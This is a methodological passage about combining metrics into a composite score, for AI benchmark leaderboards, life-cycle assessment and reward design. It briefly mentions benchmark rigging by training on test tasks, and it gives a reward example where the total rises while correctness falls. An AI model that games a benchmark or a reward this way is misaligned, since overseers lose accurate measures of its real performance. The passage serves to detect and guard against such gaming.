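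The draws can include uncertain data as well as weights. In an example by Prado and Heijungs, three hypothetical products came first in 46%, 13% and 42% of runs. To break a near tie like the one between the first and third products, Prado and Heijungs suggest asking people for their actual preferences or improving the data. But further tests are worth doing only if some plausible result would change the decision.

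### What an evaluator can publish

An evaluator can publish the individual results beside the total. In the Technology Achievement Index, the OECD handbook's running example, Finland and Japan have similar totals of 74 and 70. But Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. Someone deciding what either country should improve needs the individual scores more than the totals.

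The evaluator can also give a range of ranks, or group models whose order is uncertain, so that readers don't treat a lucky result as a real lead. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups models this way for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The top group contains 13 models if the method keeps 80% of the uncertainty in the ranks, and 29 if it keeps 99%.

A single measure of stability can hide changes at the top of a ranking. When *Benchmark Health Index* added random noise of up to 0.05 to scores normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, the new ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the original. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is stable, but in *BenchScope*, removing one benchmark also left a high rank correlation and still replaced the leader. An evaluator should therefore report separately how often first place changes. Cheating is another reason to examine the top closely, because *How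 Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds that models with high scores generally need to train on fewer of the tasks to change their rank.

Readers also need to know what produces the result. Prado-Lopez, Seager and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic multi-attribute analysis (SMAA) as an interpretation method for comparative life-cycle assessment*, compared liquid and powder laundry detergents by three methods. All three favoured liquid but differed on the environmental trade-offs, so a manufacturer trying to improve the powder would have drawn different conclusions from each about what to change.

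The evaluator should give a reason for each weight and let readers try their own. When the formula changes, it helps to score the same models under the old and new versions, so that readers can tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because the formula changed. It also helps to compare the total with an outcome it doesn't include, such as whether users finish their work. For the chatbot, the company could report that A fails the refusal limit, that B beats C if refusal has more than 30% of the weight and the other metrics share the rest equally, and that these results come from a particular set of test questions.

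If the evidence doesn't settle the choice, the evaluator should say so. Laurent and colleagues advise LCA analysts to report when a study is inconclusive and explain what could resolve it.

### What a reward designer can do

A reward designer can't give the training algorithm a range of ranks, but can keep a record of each component. Suppose the average total reward rises from 1.2 to 1.5 during training:

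| Stage | Correctness | Format | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Late | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The total appears to improve, although the model gives fewer correct answers. The designer should also record each reward's spread and its correlation with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues used that correlation to explain the failed Japanese translations, and it is similar to Becker and colleagues' measure of influence. The designer should check the correlation throughout training.

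Testing other weights takes much more computation when the score is used to train a model. An evaluator can apply 10,000 sets of weights to the same results in seconds. A reward designer can rescore a finished model's answers too, but needs another training run to find out what the model would have learned under the new weights.

A practical compromise is to test the weights on a smaller model, changing one at a time. With the correctness weight fixed at 1, halving and doubling the format and style weights takes four runs besides the original. Repeating the original run with a different random seed shows how much results vary by chance. If doubling the style weight changes accuracy no more than the repeat does, the exact weight probably matters little within that range. A larger model may respond differently, so the designer should still check the final run.

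The designer should compare these runs on metrics that none of them used as a reward, because each run will tend to look good on whatever its own weights favoured. Two sets of these metrics are useful, one for deciding when to stop a run and another that stays unused until the end.

If the designer keeps the only measure of honesty out of training, honesty becomes a missing attribute in the reward, like well-being in the platform example. When possible, the designer should measure an important outcome in two ways and train on only one of them, for example by rewarding answers that pass an automatic fact-checker and having people check a separate sample.

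### When to publish no combined score

Sometimes it is better to publish only the individual results, as ISO 14044 requires when an LCA publicly compares competing products. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier review that found negative correlations between some components of the Sustainable Society Index and recommended a scoreboard instead of a total. When doing well on one metric usually means doing badly on another, an average hides a trade-off that readers need to see.

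A total can still be useful when metrics are negatively correlated. Helpfulness and refusal may conflict, but a company still has to choose a chatbot, and a total weighted by how much of one it would trade for the other can help. The case against a total is stronger when readers have different needs and nobody has the authority to choose weights for all of them. The OECD, which publishes composite indices itself, warns that users often misinterpret them because it is unclear how their makers produced them.

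Leaving out the total also has drawbacks. Prado and Heijungs note that LCA studies faced with trade-offs often fall back on a single indicator, such as the carbon footprint, and that people who compare many indicators side by side are prone to cognitive biases. A reader of an AI scoreboard may look only at the most familiar benchmark, and a journalist may average the columns, which gives the benchmarks equal weights that no one has justified.

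A table without weights can still rule out some options. A fourth chatbot that scored 70, 60 and 71 would be worse than C on every metric, so the company could drop it without discussing values. But A, B and C each beat the others on at least one metric, so the company can't choose between them without deciding what it is willing to give up.
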